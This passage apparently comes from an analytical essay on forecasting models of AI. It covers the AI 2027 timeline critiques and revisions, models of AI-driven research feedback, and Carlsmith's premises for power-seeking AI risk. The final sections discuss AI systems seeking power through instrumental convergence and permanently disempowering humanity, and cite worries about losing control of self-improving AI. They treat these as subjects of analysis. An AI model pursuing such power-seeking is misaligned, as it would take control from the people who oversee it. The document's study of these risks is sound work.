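| 15 nanoseconds | 20,000 hours | 52.1 | 234 | 45 |

The last row comes from a test that a Reddit user ran on the model's code. It became the best-known part of a long critique published in June 2025 by titotal, a computational physicist who writes under that name. Light travels less than five meters in 15 nanoseconds. An AI that could manage only tasks of that length would be useless, yet on the superexponential curve it becomes a superhuman coder just eight months later than one that starts at 15 minutes. (In the full simulation, which also allows for slower growth, the most likely date stayed in 2026 but the median moved to 2035.)

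Some of this insensitivity is welcome in a forecast. Lifland and Jurkovic's thresholds differ by a factor of 80, but if growth is superexponential, that changes the date by only eight months. The nanosecond test is also a little unfair. It keeps the first doubling at 4.5 months, so by the time the horizon reaches 15 minutes, each doubling takes about three days, which is unlike anything METR has observed. The model's forecast still depends heavily on the measured speed of growth, though it hardly depends on the measured horizon.

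The test shows that the date comes mostly from dividing 4.5 by 0.1. The model uses some data for the 4.5 months and gives it a range of 2.5 to 9. It gives the 10 percent no range, and Lifland told AXRP that he and his coauthors had chosen it crudely because it seemed reasonable. If each doubling takes 5 percent less time than the last, the 37 months become 51; at 15 percent, they become 28. Varying both inputs together gives results from 15 months to eight and a half years.

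The superexponential curve is a weak forecast because its result depends so heavily on a number that nobody measured. It works better as an illustration of what its assumptions imply. If each doubling of the time horizon takes a constant percentage less time than the last, the horizon becomes infinite by a definite date, which few people would notice without calculating it. Like Schelling's result about mild preferences, this follows from the assumptions whether or not they describe the world.

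### The case for a faster-than-exponential curve

One of Lifland's two main arguments for superexponential growth is that the longer tasks get, the fewer new skills are needed to extend them further. A programmer who can carry out a 100-year project can probably carry out a 500-year one, since both mainly require planning, noticing mistakes and changing course. Someone who can do only one-minute tasks has to learn many different things before she can do five-minute ones. Titotal doubted that this holds for language models, which learn from examples, because there are far more examples and tutorials for short tasks than for long ones.

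Lifland's other argument is that AI will eventually beat the best people at tasks of every length, which would make its horizon infinite. An exponential curve never reaches infinity, so the trend must bend upward. Even if this is right, it doesn't determine when the horizon becomes infinite. Filan asked why someone with different intuitions couldn't fit the same data with a curve that reaches infinity in 2045. Lifland replied that this problem is unavoidable until forecasters agree on which trend to extrapolate and how.

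The data also don't determine which curve is right. Titotal fitted two curves, each with three adjustable parameters, to METR's 11 data points, and both matched the points about equally well. One reached an infinite time horizon by 2030, while the other reached only a few months by then. By choosing which points to ignore, titotal produced curves whose dates for the superhuman coder ranged from less than a year away to never.

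The authors' presentation of the model also had problems. They preferred its more complicated version, which begins by estimating when AI will match the best human score on a set of research tasks called RE-Bench. The write-up shows a curve fitted to past scores, but the simulation instead uses the forecasters' own dates, which differed considerably from the curve's. A graph that the authors had shared as AI 2027's prediction did not come from either version of the model.

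### What the authors conceded and what they defended

Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal a $500 reward for finding mistakes. They apologized for the graph, withdrew one of their arguments for superexponential growth and agreed that the RE-Bench step should perhaps be removed. But they still thought superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. They also defended publishing the model, because readers could see where the estimate came from and other forecasters could improve on it. They called it the "least bad" timeline model available and challenged others to build a better one.

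The critique supports part of this defense. Titotal could identify the 10 percent as the crucial assumption only because the authors had published their code, and nobody could have inspected a hunch that way. But the graph and the unused curve count against the defense, because both gave readers a false idea of where the dates came from.

Titotal wanted strong conceptual justification or validation against existing data before anyone bases decisions on a model. Titotal accepted rough models as an intellectual exercise, but people were making life decisions because of this one. Lifland and Kokotajlo answered that nobody can yet validate a model that includes all the important factors, and that it is better to estimate a factor by judgment than to leave it out. That is a fair reason to include a guess in a model, but it doesn't give readers a reason to trust the result more than they trust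 the guess.

One participant in the discussion suggested that the authors already had a view of the future and used the model to check it against known trends, not to generate it. A scenario would fail such a check if the model needed absurd settings to produce it. AI 2027 passes, but so would almost any scenario that has superhuman coders arriving between 2026 and 2033, because reasonable settings can move the date that far. The check can rebut the claim that 2027 is impossible, but it gives no reason to think 2027 more likely than 2032.

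When another reader proposed labeling the graphs as illustrations only, Lifland thought that would go too far, because the model deserved substantial weight in a forecast. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) reports that his median for AGI moved from 2035 in mid-2024 to 2031 in April 2025, in large part because of the model. Kokotajlo's moved from 2027 to 2028 after the model's arguments persuaded him. The group defines AGI as AI at least as good as top experts at nearly all mental work. The two forecasts ended up closer together after both men worked on the same explicit model, which is some evidence that they were using it to reason and not just to justify conclusions they already held.

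### Is a poor model better than none?

A writer on AI governance accepted most of titotal's technical points but objected that people who ignore AI 2027 are also making a bet. Someone who stays in her job relies on an implicit model in which staying is usually wise. This is Epstein's argument about implicit models, applied to careers. Titotal had recommended plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty, but the writer doubted that such plans always exist. A person who wants to influence policy should probably join a government now if AGI is three years away, but spend a decade becoming an expert if it is thirty years away. A compromise might serve her badly in both cases.

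Gregory Lewis, another participant, took titotal to be saying that the model should not persuade anyone who didn't already find the scenario credible. He thought that if people must use models to make decisions, they should use a wide range of them, including some in which progress stalls, and give this one very little weight. Bankes made a similar proposal for models that nobody can validate. Lifland agreed that people should avoid actions that would go badly wrong if AGI takes a long time, but added that choosing a robust plan is hard without some idea of how likely each future is.

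Another commenter denied that a poor model is better than none. The commenter cited the economist Paul Samuelson's forecasts that the Soviet economy would overtake the American one, and "Growth in a Time of Debt", a 2010 paper that politicians used to defend cuts in public spending until other economists found a spreadsheet error in it. These cases show that numbers can make a bad argument seem more authoritative than it is. But politicians might have chosen no better without the numbers, so the cases don't establish that unaided judgment is generally safer.

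A more useful comparison is with a simpler model, like the random walk that Meese and Rogoff used for exchange rates. The obvious candidate here is a straight extrapolation of METR's trend. If the 80 percent horizon was 15 minutes in April 2025, different assumptions imply different values for December 2026:

| Assumption | 80% horizon in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Doubling every 7 months, METR's long-run trend in 2025 | 1.8 hours |
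| Doubling every 4.5 months | 5.4 hours |
| Doubling every 4 months | 8 hours |
| First doubling in 4.5 months, each later one 10% faster | 12 hours |

A reading of two hours would be strong evidence against the superexponential curve, but ten hours would barely support it, because steady doublings every four months would give nearly the same figure. By the time the curves differ enough to tell apart, METR may have no tasks long enough to measure the difference.

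### The December 2025 model

The AI Futures Project replaced the timeline model eight months after publishing it. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives several purposes for the new version. It is meant to show readers why the authors hold their views, help the authors weigh many arguments together and find which matter most, and make the forecast easier to adjust when new data arrive. It is also meant to forecast, but the authors warn that nobody should trust it completely and that only some of its inputs are based on data, while the rest are "intuitive guesses". Readers can replace those guesses with their own on a website.

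The new model still extrapolates METR's horizon, but against effective compute instead of calendar time. Effective compute is the computing used to train a system, adjusted upward for better algorithms. If companies run short of chips or money, effective compute and the horizon both grow more slowly. The main milestone is now an "automated coder", which arrives when a leading AI company would rather dismiss all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. Later stages of the model cover the automation of research and the feedback this could cause.

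With Lifland's median settings, the old model put the superhuman coder in January 2027 if growth was superexponential and in September 2028 if it was exponential. The new model, also with his median settings, gave December 2031. The authors divided the five-year difference from the superexponential case into approximate parts:

| Change to the model | Delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before the superhuman coder arrives | 2 years |
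| New estimates of various inputs, mainly for the growth of the horizon | 1 year |
| Computing and research staff grow more slowly | 1 year |
| Experiments need computing, which the old model had left out as an input | 1 year |

The largest part of the delay came from correcting the old model's assumption that if AI makes research twice as fast, progress will also be twice as fast for as long as the help continues. Researchers find the easy improvements first, so later ones take more work and progress less than doubles in speed. The old code also contained a bug that exaggerated how much AI would help in the meantime. Titotal had already noticed that the old equations, run backward, implied that AI progress was about two thirds faster in 2025 than in 2022, although Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had sped up progress on algorithms by only 3 to 30 percent.

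The authors attribute only about 0.6 years of the delay to a new measurement, which showed that the 80 percent horizon had grown more slowly than they expected. They say that improving the model changed their views more than new evidence did.

### Learning or fragility

The authors learned from correcting the model. Research had diminishing returns in April 2025 just as it did in December, but they had overlooked this. Titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, helped them find problems in it. No one could have pointed out a bug if Lifland had only offered "2027" as a hunch.

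If a date can move by five years while the world barely changes, readers should have given it little weight from the start. The new model gives only a 9 percent chance that the superhuman coder will arrive before the old version's median date. Lifland had partly allowed for this in April 2025. The model's median was then December 2028, but he published a personal median of 2030 because he expected the model to contain mistakes he hadn't found.

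Later revisions can help distinguish between the two explanations. If the authors are learning, their corrections should get smaller over time and depend more on measurements. If the model is fragile, each new version will change the forecast by a large amount. A forecast can also become stable because the authors have stopped changing their assumptions, so stability is evidence for the model only if critics are still looking for errors.

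### Most likely years and medians in the press

When the December model came out, several newspapers reported that a leading expert had delayed his date for the end of humanity. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project published a correction. The *Guardian* and others had implied that the authors were once confident about 2027, which they never were. Several newspapers had also compared the year the authors used to think most likely with the new model's output at median settings, which are different quantities.

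Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10 percent chance of arriving in 2026, 20 percent in 2027, 15 percent in 2028, 10 percent in 2029 and 45 percent later or never. Her most likely year is 2027, but her median is 2029, because the total passes 50 percent that year. If she later moves her median to 2030, a reporter who remembers only "2027" will describe a three-year delay, although her median moved by only one year.

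Kokotajlo's median for AGI had actually moved from 2028 to the end of 2030. The year he thought most likely had moved less, to around 2028 or 2029. Some papers also attributed to him dates that came from Lifland's settings, which the website showed by default and labeled as Lifland's.

The way AI 2027 was presented made the reporters' mistakes easy to make. Its authors admitted that they had not prominently displayed their old medians or new most likely years. They had also put 2027 in the title, although it was not the lead author's median when he published the scenario. The year was easier to repeat than the qualification that came with it, as was Report 9's figure of 510,000 deaths. Lifland told AXRP that the name contributed to readers focusing on the date more than the group had anticipated.

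### The 2026 updates

In April 2026 the AI Futures Project's next revision, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. New systems had continued METR's fast recent trend, so the two forecasters cut their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months.

This time, much of the change came from measurements. But Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. If horizons double steadily every four months, that alone brings the date forward by about six months. His reason may be good, but another forecaster who was just as impressed could have kept the threshold at three years.

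By August the AI Futures Project agreed with its critics about the main weakness of time horizons. Nobody knows what horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. The group therefore added two alternatives, the revenue of AI companies and "coding uplift", which is how many times faster programmers work with AI than without it. It now gives uplift the most weight.

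A simple version of the uplift method assumes that the amount by which uplift exceeds 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that this excess doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The excess therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder in the spring of 2028.

The method makes the target easier to interpret, but the starting point is harder to measure. Anthropic's staff put their own uplift at about 4 in an internal survey, while Kokotajlo treats 1.04, from a study by METR, as roughly a lower bound. The method gives 13 months from a starting point of 4 and 44 months from 1.04. METR (2026) explains that its figures are probably too low because many developers no longer want to do half their work without AI, even for $50 an hour, and 30 to 50 percent said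 they had held back some tasks for that reason. The study therefore misses the people and tasks that AI helps most. Anthropic's staff, by contrast, may overestimate how much their own company's product helps them.

Methods based on time horizons, uplift and revenue gave similar dates for an automated coder, which made the authors somewhat more confident. The agreement would be stronger evidence if different people had chosen the inputs to each method, but Kokotajlo chose his own inputs for all of them. He and his colleagues say that they tried not to look at the results while choosing, with one exception for Lifland, and concede that they may still have been biased toward their existing views.

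The revisions since December look more like the result of learning than a sign that the model is fragile. The dates moved by five years, then by one and a half or two, and then only slightly. But two updates are too few to establish a pattern, and the authors were still changing which quantities they extrapolated.

### Grading the scenario

The authors also compare the scenario itself with what has happened. In April 2026 they estimated that events were moving at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. In August they estimated 70 to 90 percent, depending on which measures they included and how they combined them. If progress continued at 75 percent of the scenario's pace, the automated coder, which the scenario places at the start of 2027, would arrive in the middle of that year.

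Publishing such a record makes it harder for the authors to forget their misses. They say the scenario described the spread of automated coding in early 2026 well. It also predicted that China would consolidate its AI companies into one national effort by the middle of the year, which had not happened as far as they could tell. The scenario greatly overestimated how much the public would be thinking about AI, at least on the survey they had chosen. But the authors are grading their own predictions, and they changed the set between the two estimates by dropping some older ones. Someone outside the group could check their spreadsheet using a fixed list of predictions.

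Accurate predictions so far are also little evidence for the scenario's boldest claim, that AI will improve itself so quickly in 2027 that it surpasses humans within a year. Someone who expected fast but steady progress could have predicted much of what happened up to August 2026 without expecting a sharp acceleration afterward. The same problem arose with World3, whose runs had hardly begun to diverge when researchers compared them with data.

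The August update also changed what the dates mean. The group's earlier supporting documents had implied that the forecasts allowed for slowdowns with non-technical causes, such as government intervention, but the authors had given this little thought and some had assumed the opposite. The AI Futures Project now states that its dates apply only if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, which makes them projections. If a government halts the largest training runs and no automated coder appears by 2030, the authors can fairly say that their condition was not met. They can't say this about the dates they published in April 2025, because they had not yet stated the condition.

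## Models of automated AI research as guides to dynamics and data

The later stages of the AI Futures Model cover a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research and the research produces better AI. Other researchers have modeled this loop too, several of them to learn how it might behave and which numbers were worth measuring, not only to predict a date. Both purposes are on Epstein's list. A model serves the first purpose if it implies something that informed people did not expect and that still holds under reasonable changes to the model's settings. It serves the second if somebody collects data because of the model and the data affect the answer.

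### When AI does the research

Let A be software efficiency. If A doubles, developers need half as much computing to train a system of a given ability. Let L be the amount of research labor. A common assumption, which forecasters took from economists' models of innovation, is

growth rate of A = c × L^λ × A^(−β)

The exponent λ describes how much extra labor helps. At λ = 0.8, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only 1.74 times as fast, perhaps because they duplicate some of one another's work. The exponent β describes how quickly improvements get harder to find. If β is 1 and labor stays constant, each doubling of A takes twice as long as the last.

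Now suppose AI does the research, and each doubling of efficiency also lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. L is then proportional to A, and the equation becomes

growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ − β)

If λ exceeds β, growth speeds up as A rises, and if λ is smaller, growth slows down. Each doubling of A changes the growth rate by a factor of 2^(λ − β). With β = 1 and λ = 1.2, each doubling takes about 0.87 times as long as the last. With λ = 0.8, it takes 1.15 times as long. If the first doubling takes a year, ten doublings take about six years in the first case and twenty in the second. (A λ of 1.2 would be high for human researchers, but only the difference between the exponents matters here, so λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5 would give the same result as 1.2 and 1.)

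If λ exceeded β by 0.15, each doubling would take 10 percent less time than the one before, as the AI 2027 timeline model assumed for time horizons. Researchers can at least try to estimate λ and β, unlike that 10 percent.

The constant c affects how long the first doubling takes but not whether later ones get shorter. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a related model. More productive research can speed up progress without making it self-amplifying, and a system can become self-amplifying before anyone sees it accelerate. The speed of progress is therefore poor evidence of whether it is self-amplifying.

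### Scarce computing power for experiments

AI researchers also need chips to run experiments. To include this, we can replace L in the first equation with L^(2/3) × E^(1/3), where E is the computing available for experiments and is held fixed. Raising this expression to the power of 1.2 raises L to the power of only 0.8. The loop now slows down instead of speeding up, even though λ and β are unchanged.

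Under that formula, enough labor can still make up for any shortage of chips. A stricter formula for the research input R is

1/R = 1/L + 1/E

Here R can never exceed E, no matter how many AI researchers there are. The table compares the formulas at λ = 1.2 and β = 1. In the last column, E starts at 20 times L, so chips hardly matter at first.

| Doubling of A | Months with no bottleneck | Months if research input is L^(2/3) × E^(1/3) | Months if research input can't exceed E |
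|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 10 | 14 | 11 |
| Third | 9 | 16 | 11 |
| Fourth | 8 | 18 | 13 |
| Fifth | 7 | 21 | 16 |
| Sixth | 6 | 24 | 23 |

In the last column, growth speeds up slightly before it slows, and eventually each doubling takes almost twice as long as the one before. The first two doublings look much like those with no bottleneck, so nobody could predict the slowdown from them alone. Telling the cases apart early would require finding out how well extra labor can replace experiments. The table shows only the effect of feedback without more chips, but real companies keep buying chips, so actual progress need not slow down like this.

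### What larger models add

In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) says he aims to develop "a framework to estimate takeoff speeds". He measures takeoff speed by the time between AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, and AI that could automate all of them. He used the biological anchors to estimate the compute required for full automation. His best guess was that this takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as the 20 percent level.

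In Davidson's model, AI can help with research before it can do every task. If AI takes over half of the tasks, people can concentrate on the other half, and output at least doubles. With his preferred settings, output can't rise more than eightfold, even with unlimited AI labor, because people still have to do the remaining tasks. AI also speeds up chip design and enlarges the economy that pays for the chips. With rising human investment alone, takeoff lasts about 12 years, but AI's help cuts this to about five. When Davidson varied the inputs together, the median was three years, and the middle 80 percent of results ran from under one year to more than twelve.

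Epoch AI's GATE is a model of the world economy in which an imaginary planner divides output between consumption, AI and other investment. The planner invests according to the expected payoff, so spending on AI can rise long before AI earns much. In Davidson's model, investment instead follows rules that he set. According to the technical paper, *GATE* (2025), the model is meant to help policymakers, economists and AI researchers "in scoping potential trajectories of AI advancement" and to "guide and structure the debate". In the model's documentation, Epoch AI states that the outputs are not its own forecasts and recommends the model mainly for qualitative dynamics. The outputs are projections from assumptions that users can change on a website.

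Davidson and Thomas Houlden's 2025 model starts at the point where AI research is fully automated. It estimates how large and how fast an "intelligence explosion" driven by software alone would be, and it adds a limit on how efficient software can get. Davidson and Houlden thought it about 60 percent likely that more than three years of progress would happen in one year, and about 20 percent likely that more than ten years of progress would.

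Without a limit on software improvement, A in the simple equation becomes infinite after 93 months if λ = 1.2 and the first doubling takes one year. If software can improve only a thousandfold, the feedback ends after about 70 months. Davidson and Houlden estimated the real limit partly by interviewing people about how far AI could surpass the brain's efficiency. Davidson has called these estimates especially speculative and agreed that the true uncertainty is much wider than the range they simulated.

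### Discovered or assumed?

Modelers build the feedback loop into these models as an assumption, so it is not a finding from running them. The loop also doesn't determine how fast anything grows, since a feedback structure "supplies no growth law by itself" (*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, 2026). Whether growth speeds up depends on the values the modeler chooses for λ and β.

The models can still provide counterexamples for people who think the answer is obvious. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) quotes the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" bring about an intelligence explosion. The case with λ = 0.8 is a counterexample, since AI does all the research and growth slows down. The case with λ = 1.2 is a counterexample to the opposite claim, that growth can't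 speed up if improvements get steadily harder to find. Growth speeds up in this case because the number of AI researchers rises faster than the difficulty. Like Schelling's board, these examples show that an outcome isn't inevitable, but they don't predict what will happen.

In Davidson's model, if the computing needed for full automation is fixed, a slower takeoff means that full automation arrives sooner, whereas many people would expect it to arrive later. Suppose full automation requires 10³⁶ FLOP. If 20 percent automation requires 10³² FLOP, AI gives researchers little help until training runs get that large. If 20 percent automation requires only 10³⁰ FLOP, AI starts helping earlier and full automation arrives sooner, although more time passes between the two milestones.

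In Davidson's full set of simulations, early AI and fast takeoff do go together, because the requirement for full automation also varies and a low requirement leads to both. So the same model supports opposite statements about takeoff and timing, depending on what the user holds fixed. The first result is a discovery about the assumptions, but it depends on partial automation speeding up research substantially. If the remaining human tasks held research back more than Davidson assumed, an early start would bring less benefit. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, a post about a draft of the report, he gave some conclusions that he thought would hold even for readers who reject the framework.

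Cunningham and colleagues derive another result that holds across many settings. Suppose training has two necessary steps, each using half of the computing, and AI can improve only one. Even if that step no longer needs any computing, the total falls only by half. Progress can therefore speed up for a while and then stall, a pattern they call a growth spurt. This result doesn't depend on a particular value of λ, only on there being a step that AI can't improve. They also point out that AI could get much better at optimizing algorithms but not at other work, so the loop could accelerate while most of the economy changed little.

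*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* also raises the possibility that if companies share their improvements, the whole field can become self-amplifying even when no company would be on its own. Measuring a single company may therefore not show whether the field is self-amplifying.

GATE's findings are harder to separate from its assumptions. Epoch AI reports that GATE consistently yields enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades, even under conservative assumptions about research. But the model assumes that every task can be automated with enough compute, so the agreement between runs is not evidence for that assumption. With the default settings, the model's planner immediately devotes 20 percent of world output, nearly $20 trillion a year, to AI. Epoch AI calls this result unrealistic. One limitation it cites is the assumption that AI can replace all human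 labor without robots or other equipment.

GATE also leaves out AI's effect on research in fields other than AI, which might make its growth figures too low. According to the technical paper, including this effect could make future consumption unbounded, which the planner's calculation can't easily handle. The modelers therefore excluded runaway growth from this source to keep the mathematics workable.

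Some surprising results might not even follow from a model's assumptions. Epoch AI later wrote that GATE has more than forty parameters and add-ons that can make the simulation unstable. In GATE's documentation, Epoch advises users who get an unintuitive result to change the settings slightly and see whether the result persists. That is good advice, but it is awkward for a modeler hoping for surprises, because surprising results are also the most likely to be errors. The two-equation model has an advantage here because anyone can check it by hand.

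### Did the models change what people measured?

Davidson ranked his inputs by how much they affected takeoff speed. The top two, in order, were the computing required for full automation and the distance between the 20 percent level and full automation, but nobody can measure either before building such systems. The next two were λ, which is how much faster progress gets when research effort doubles, and the overall return to software research. Researchers can estimate both from history.

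Suppose labor and efficiency have both grown at constant rates for years. In the first equation, the growth rate of A stays constant only if λ times the growth rate of labor equals β times the growth rate of A. The ratio λ/β, which economists call the return to research, is therefore the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of labor. If it is above 1, the simple loop speeds up. Davidson estimated, from data he considered shaky, that efficiency doubled 1.25 times for each doubling of cumulative research spending. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, concluded from such evidence that feedback could overcome diminishing returns. They also examined two bottlenecks, the months it takes to train a system and the cost of experiments, and found possible ways around both.

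It is reasonable to credit the models with this work. A company can sell AI without knowing its return to research, and the number became important because modelers had shown that it determines whether the loop speeds up. The same is true of attempts to measure how far labor can replace computing, which Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu studied in 2025 by looking at how companies responded to changes in relative prices. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, describe the findings as inconclusive, so modeling led to a good question that the available data were not enough to answer.

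The clearest case is a much smaller model. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, April 2026) compares an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. The robot easily picks the low apples and then has few left within reach. Cunningham and Shetty built the model "to help measure the contribution that autonomous agents are making".

In July, Cunningham, Shetty and two colleagues at METR published a measurement of this kind. They had agents try to speed up the training of a small language model and compared the cost with what human contributors needed, roughly $2,500 of labor for each 1 percent gain. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars. This fits the model, though the evidence comes from one task and the agents' curve comes from a single run. The study is still a good example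 of a model guiding data collection, because the same people stated the purpose before taking the measurement.

Trials and surveys of AI's effect on programmers are weaker evidence that these models influence data collection, because employers and economists would want such numbers even if nobody had modeled how AI could speed up AI research. In an early 2025 trial by METR, AI made experienced open-source developers less productive. Technical workers in a 2026 METR survey estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive.

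The models do reveal a gap in these studies. To judge the loop, a researcher needs to know how much a given improvement in AI adds to research, but most studies compare working with AI to working without it. Cunningham and colleagues therefore call for randomized trials that measure the benefit of extra capability. For example, a company could randomly assign teams to an older or a newer system and compare their progress.

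AI companies also published their own measures in 2026. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* links such measures to the worry that people could lose control of systems able to build their own successors. Cunningham and colleagues cite two of its figures. The lines of code each engineer merged per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. When Anthropic compared decisions by AI and human researchers, its Mythos Preview model did better 64 percent of the time, up from 50 percent for models released in 2025. But more lines of code do not necessarily mean more progress, and a company chooses which comparisons to publish.

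OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on AI rises from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. Most of the increase came after July, and he guesses that employees had just gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. Cunningham and colleagues want a similar figure, the share of all research spending that goes to running AI. Calculating that share from the median per researcher would also require the company's total spending on salaries and experiments.

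The companies published much of this before Cunningham and colleagues released their list of desired data, so the list can't have prompted it. In a note for METR (2026), two of these researchers call the recent releases useful but say the companies could share much more. The list includes the growth of algorithmic efficiency, a breakdown of research spending, and direct measures such as the share of technical advances that AI produced. It will have succeeded if companies start to publish these items, especially if they hadn't already planned to.

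The claim that earlier timeline models prompted METR's time-horizon measure is unproven. If they did, it might be the most important example of timeline models prompting data collection. Cotra used the word "horizon" five years earlier, but in a different sense, and the shared word doesn't show that her model led to the measure. There is better evidence that METR's measurements influenced the AI 2027 model and its successor.

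### Is the feedback self-sustaining yet?

Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress would keep speeding up with no growth in human labor, chips or other outside inputs. In their model this requires

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

They estimated the first term by assuming that efficiency and research inputs both triple every year, which gives exactly 1. To measure capability, they used the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI combines many test results into a single scale. Doubling a system's training compute raises its score by about 4.5 points, and they assumed that doubling software efficiency has the same effect. This makes the third term about 6.5 in their units. The condition holds if one more point on the index raises research effort by at least 15 percent.

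Cunningham and colleagues had almost no direct evidence on this, so they made a rough calculation. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI's benefit to programmers was not clearly above zero. If productivity has since quadrupled, as Anthropic's staff estimated, it has risen by about 9 percent per point. This is below 15 percent, so they conclude that feedback is probably not yet self-sustaining. They add that the true figure may be even lower, because the staff's estimate is probably too high and programming is only part of research.

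The conclusion depends heavily on the first term. The paper lists several estimates of how fast efficiency grows, and the threshold changes with them as follows if research inputs still triple each year.

| Yearly growth in efficiency | What the estimate covers | Return to research | Gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | The initial stage of training, for the largest systems | 0.8 | 18% |
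| 3-fold | The initial stage of training | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | All stages of development | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold | All stages of development | 2.1 | 7% |

With the last estimate, a gain of 9 percent per point would be enough. Testing the finding that feedback is too weak therefore requires better measurements of both efficiency and AI's help.

The average also doesn't show when the productivity gains occurred. If AI added nothing over the first eight of the 16 points and quadrupled productivity over the last eight, the recent gain would be 19 percent per point, above their threshold. The fourfold figure comes from a survey about a different model, Mythos Preview, so it doesn't match the 16 points exactly. Cunningham and colleagues agree that the effect is probably increasing and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

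Their calculation leaves out the money that better AI brings in, which pays for more chips and data. They expected this loop to be slower, but including it could only strengthen the feedback. However, experiments or data may become bottlenecks. The agents stopped finding improvements after a few thousand dollars of spending, which suggests that running AI for longer may not help much.

The METR note describes its calibration as "very loose and meant to be a first draft". It also explains that the purpose of studying feedback is to forecast capabilities. Finding out what to measure is a step toward prediction here, so the model will eventually be subject to Friedman's test of predictive accuracy.

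## What AI risk models show about disagreement and strategic behavior

New measurements of AI can show whether a timeline model forecasts well. Models of AI catastrophe are rarely tested this way, and modelers have mostly claimed other purposes for them. Some break a catastrophe into steps so that people can see which step they disagree about. Others are small game-theory models that show how competition could affect caution.

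### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith estimated the chance that AI systems will permanently take power from humanity by 2070. Carlsmith, who like Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy, considered systems that make plans, understand what power would let them do, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as military strategy. The worry, known as instrumental convergence, is that such a system would seek power whatever its final goal, because power helps with almost any goal.

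Each probability in the table assumes that the premises above it are true.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
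| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all humans permanently lose power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces how good humanity's future can be | 95% | 5.1% |

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note saying that his estimate had risen from about 5 percent to more than 10. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1 to about 40 percent, and he admitted that his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending partly on his mood. This variation makes the estimate a poor forecast, but he had asked readers to hold the numbers "very lightly". He gave them mainly because he thought they would express his views better than a phrase like "significant risk" and make disagreement more productive.

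His 2022 note does little for that purpose because it gives only the new total, so readers can't tell which premises he changed his mind about.

### Where the reviewers disagreed

Open Philanthropy invited reviews of the report, and twelve reviewers let it publish their probabilities. Their totals ranged from 0.00002 percent to more than 77 percent. The breakdowns from four reviewers give information that the totals leave out. These four include Eli Lifland, who later worked on AI 2027, and an anonymous engineer on an AI research team.

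| Premise | Ben Garfinkel | Eli Lifland | David Wallace | Engineer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible and affordable | 30% | 65% | 10% | 90% |
| Strong incentives | 80% | 90% | 80% | 50% |
| Safe versions much harder | 15% | 75% | 30% | 80% |
| Over $1 trillion of damage | 50% | 90% | 95% | 10% |
| Humans lose power | 30% | 80% | 75% | 90% |
| Existential catastrophe | 75% | 95% | None given | 70% |
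| Total | 0.4% | 30% | 2% | 2% |

Wallace and the engineer both arrive at 2 percent, but for nearly opposite reasons that their totals don't show. Wallace doubts that anyone will build such systems by 2070, whereas the engineer expects them but thinks people will learn from early failures in time to prevent the worst ones. If a company built such a system next year and neither man changed his other answers, Wallace's total would rise to about 17 percent and the engineer's would barely move.

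Lifland's total is 74 times Garfinkel's. They differ most on whether safe versions are harder to build, by a factor of 5, followed by 2.7 on whether humans lose power and 2.2 on whether anyone can build the systems in time. To understand their disagreement, they should probably start with the difficulty of building safe systems.

Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later put the same questions to 21 superforecasters. They gave the first three premises higher probabilities than Carlsmith had, including 58 percent rather than 40 for the difficulty of building safe systems. But they gave only a 5 percent chance that the damage would grow until humans lost power, compared with his 40 percent, and their overall estimate was 1 percent. They also gave the last premise 40 percent, compared with his 95. Carlsmith regarded that premise as largely a question of ethics, and dividing the argument into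 premises lets readers separate it from the questions of fact.

Knowing where they disagreed did not lead Carlsmith and the superforecasters to agree. Carlsmith wrote that their arguments hadn't persuaded him much, though their estimates made him somewhat more skeptical of his own.

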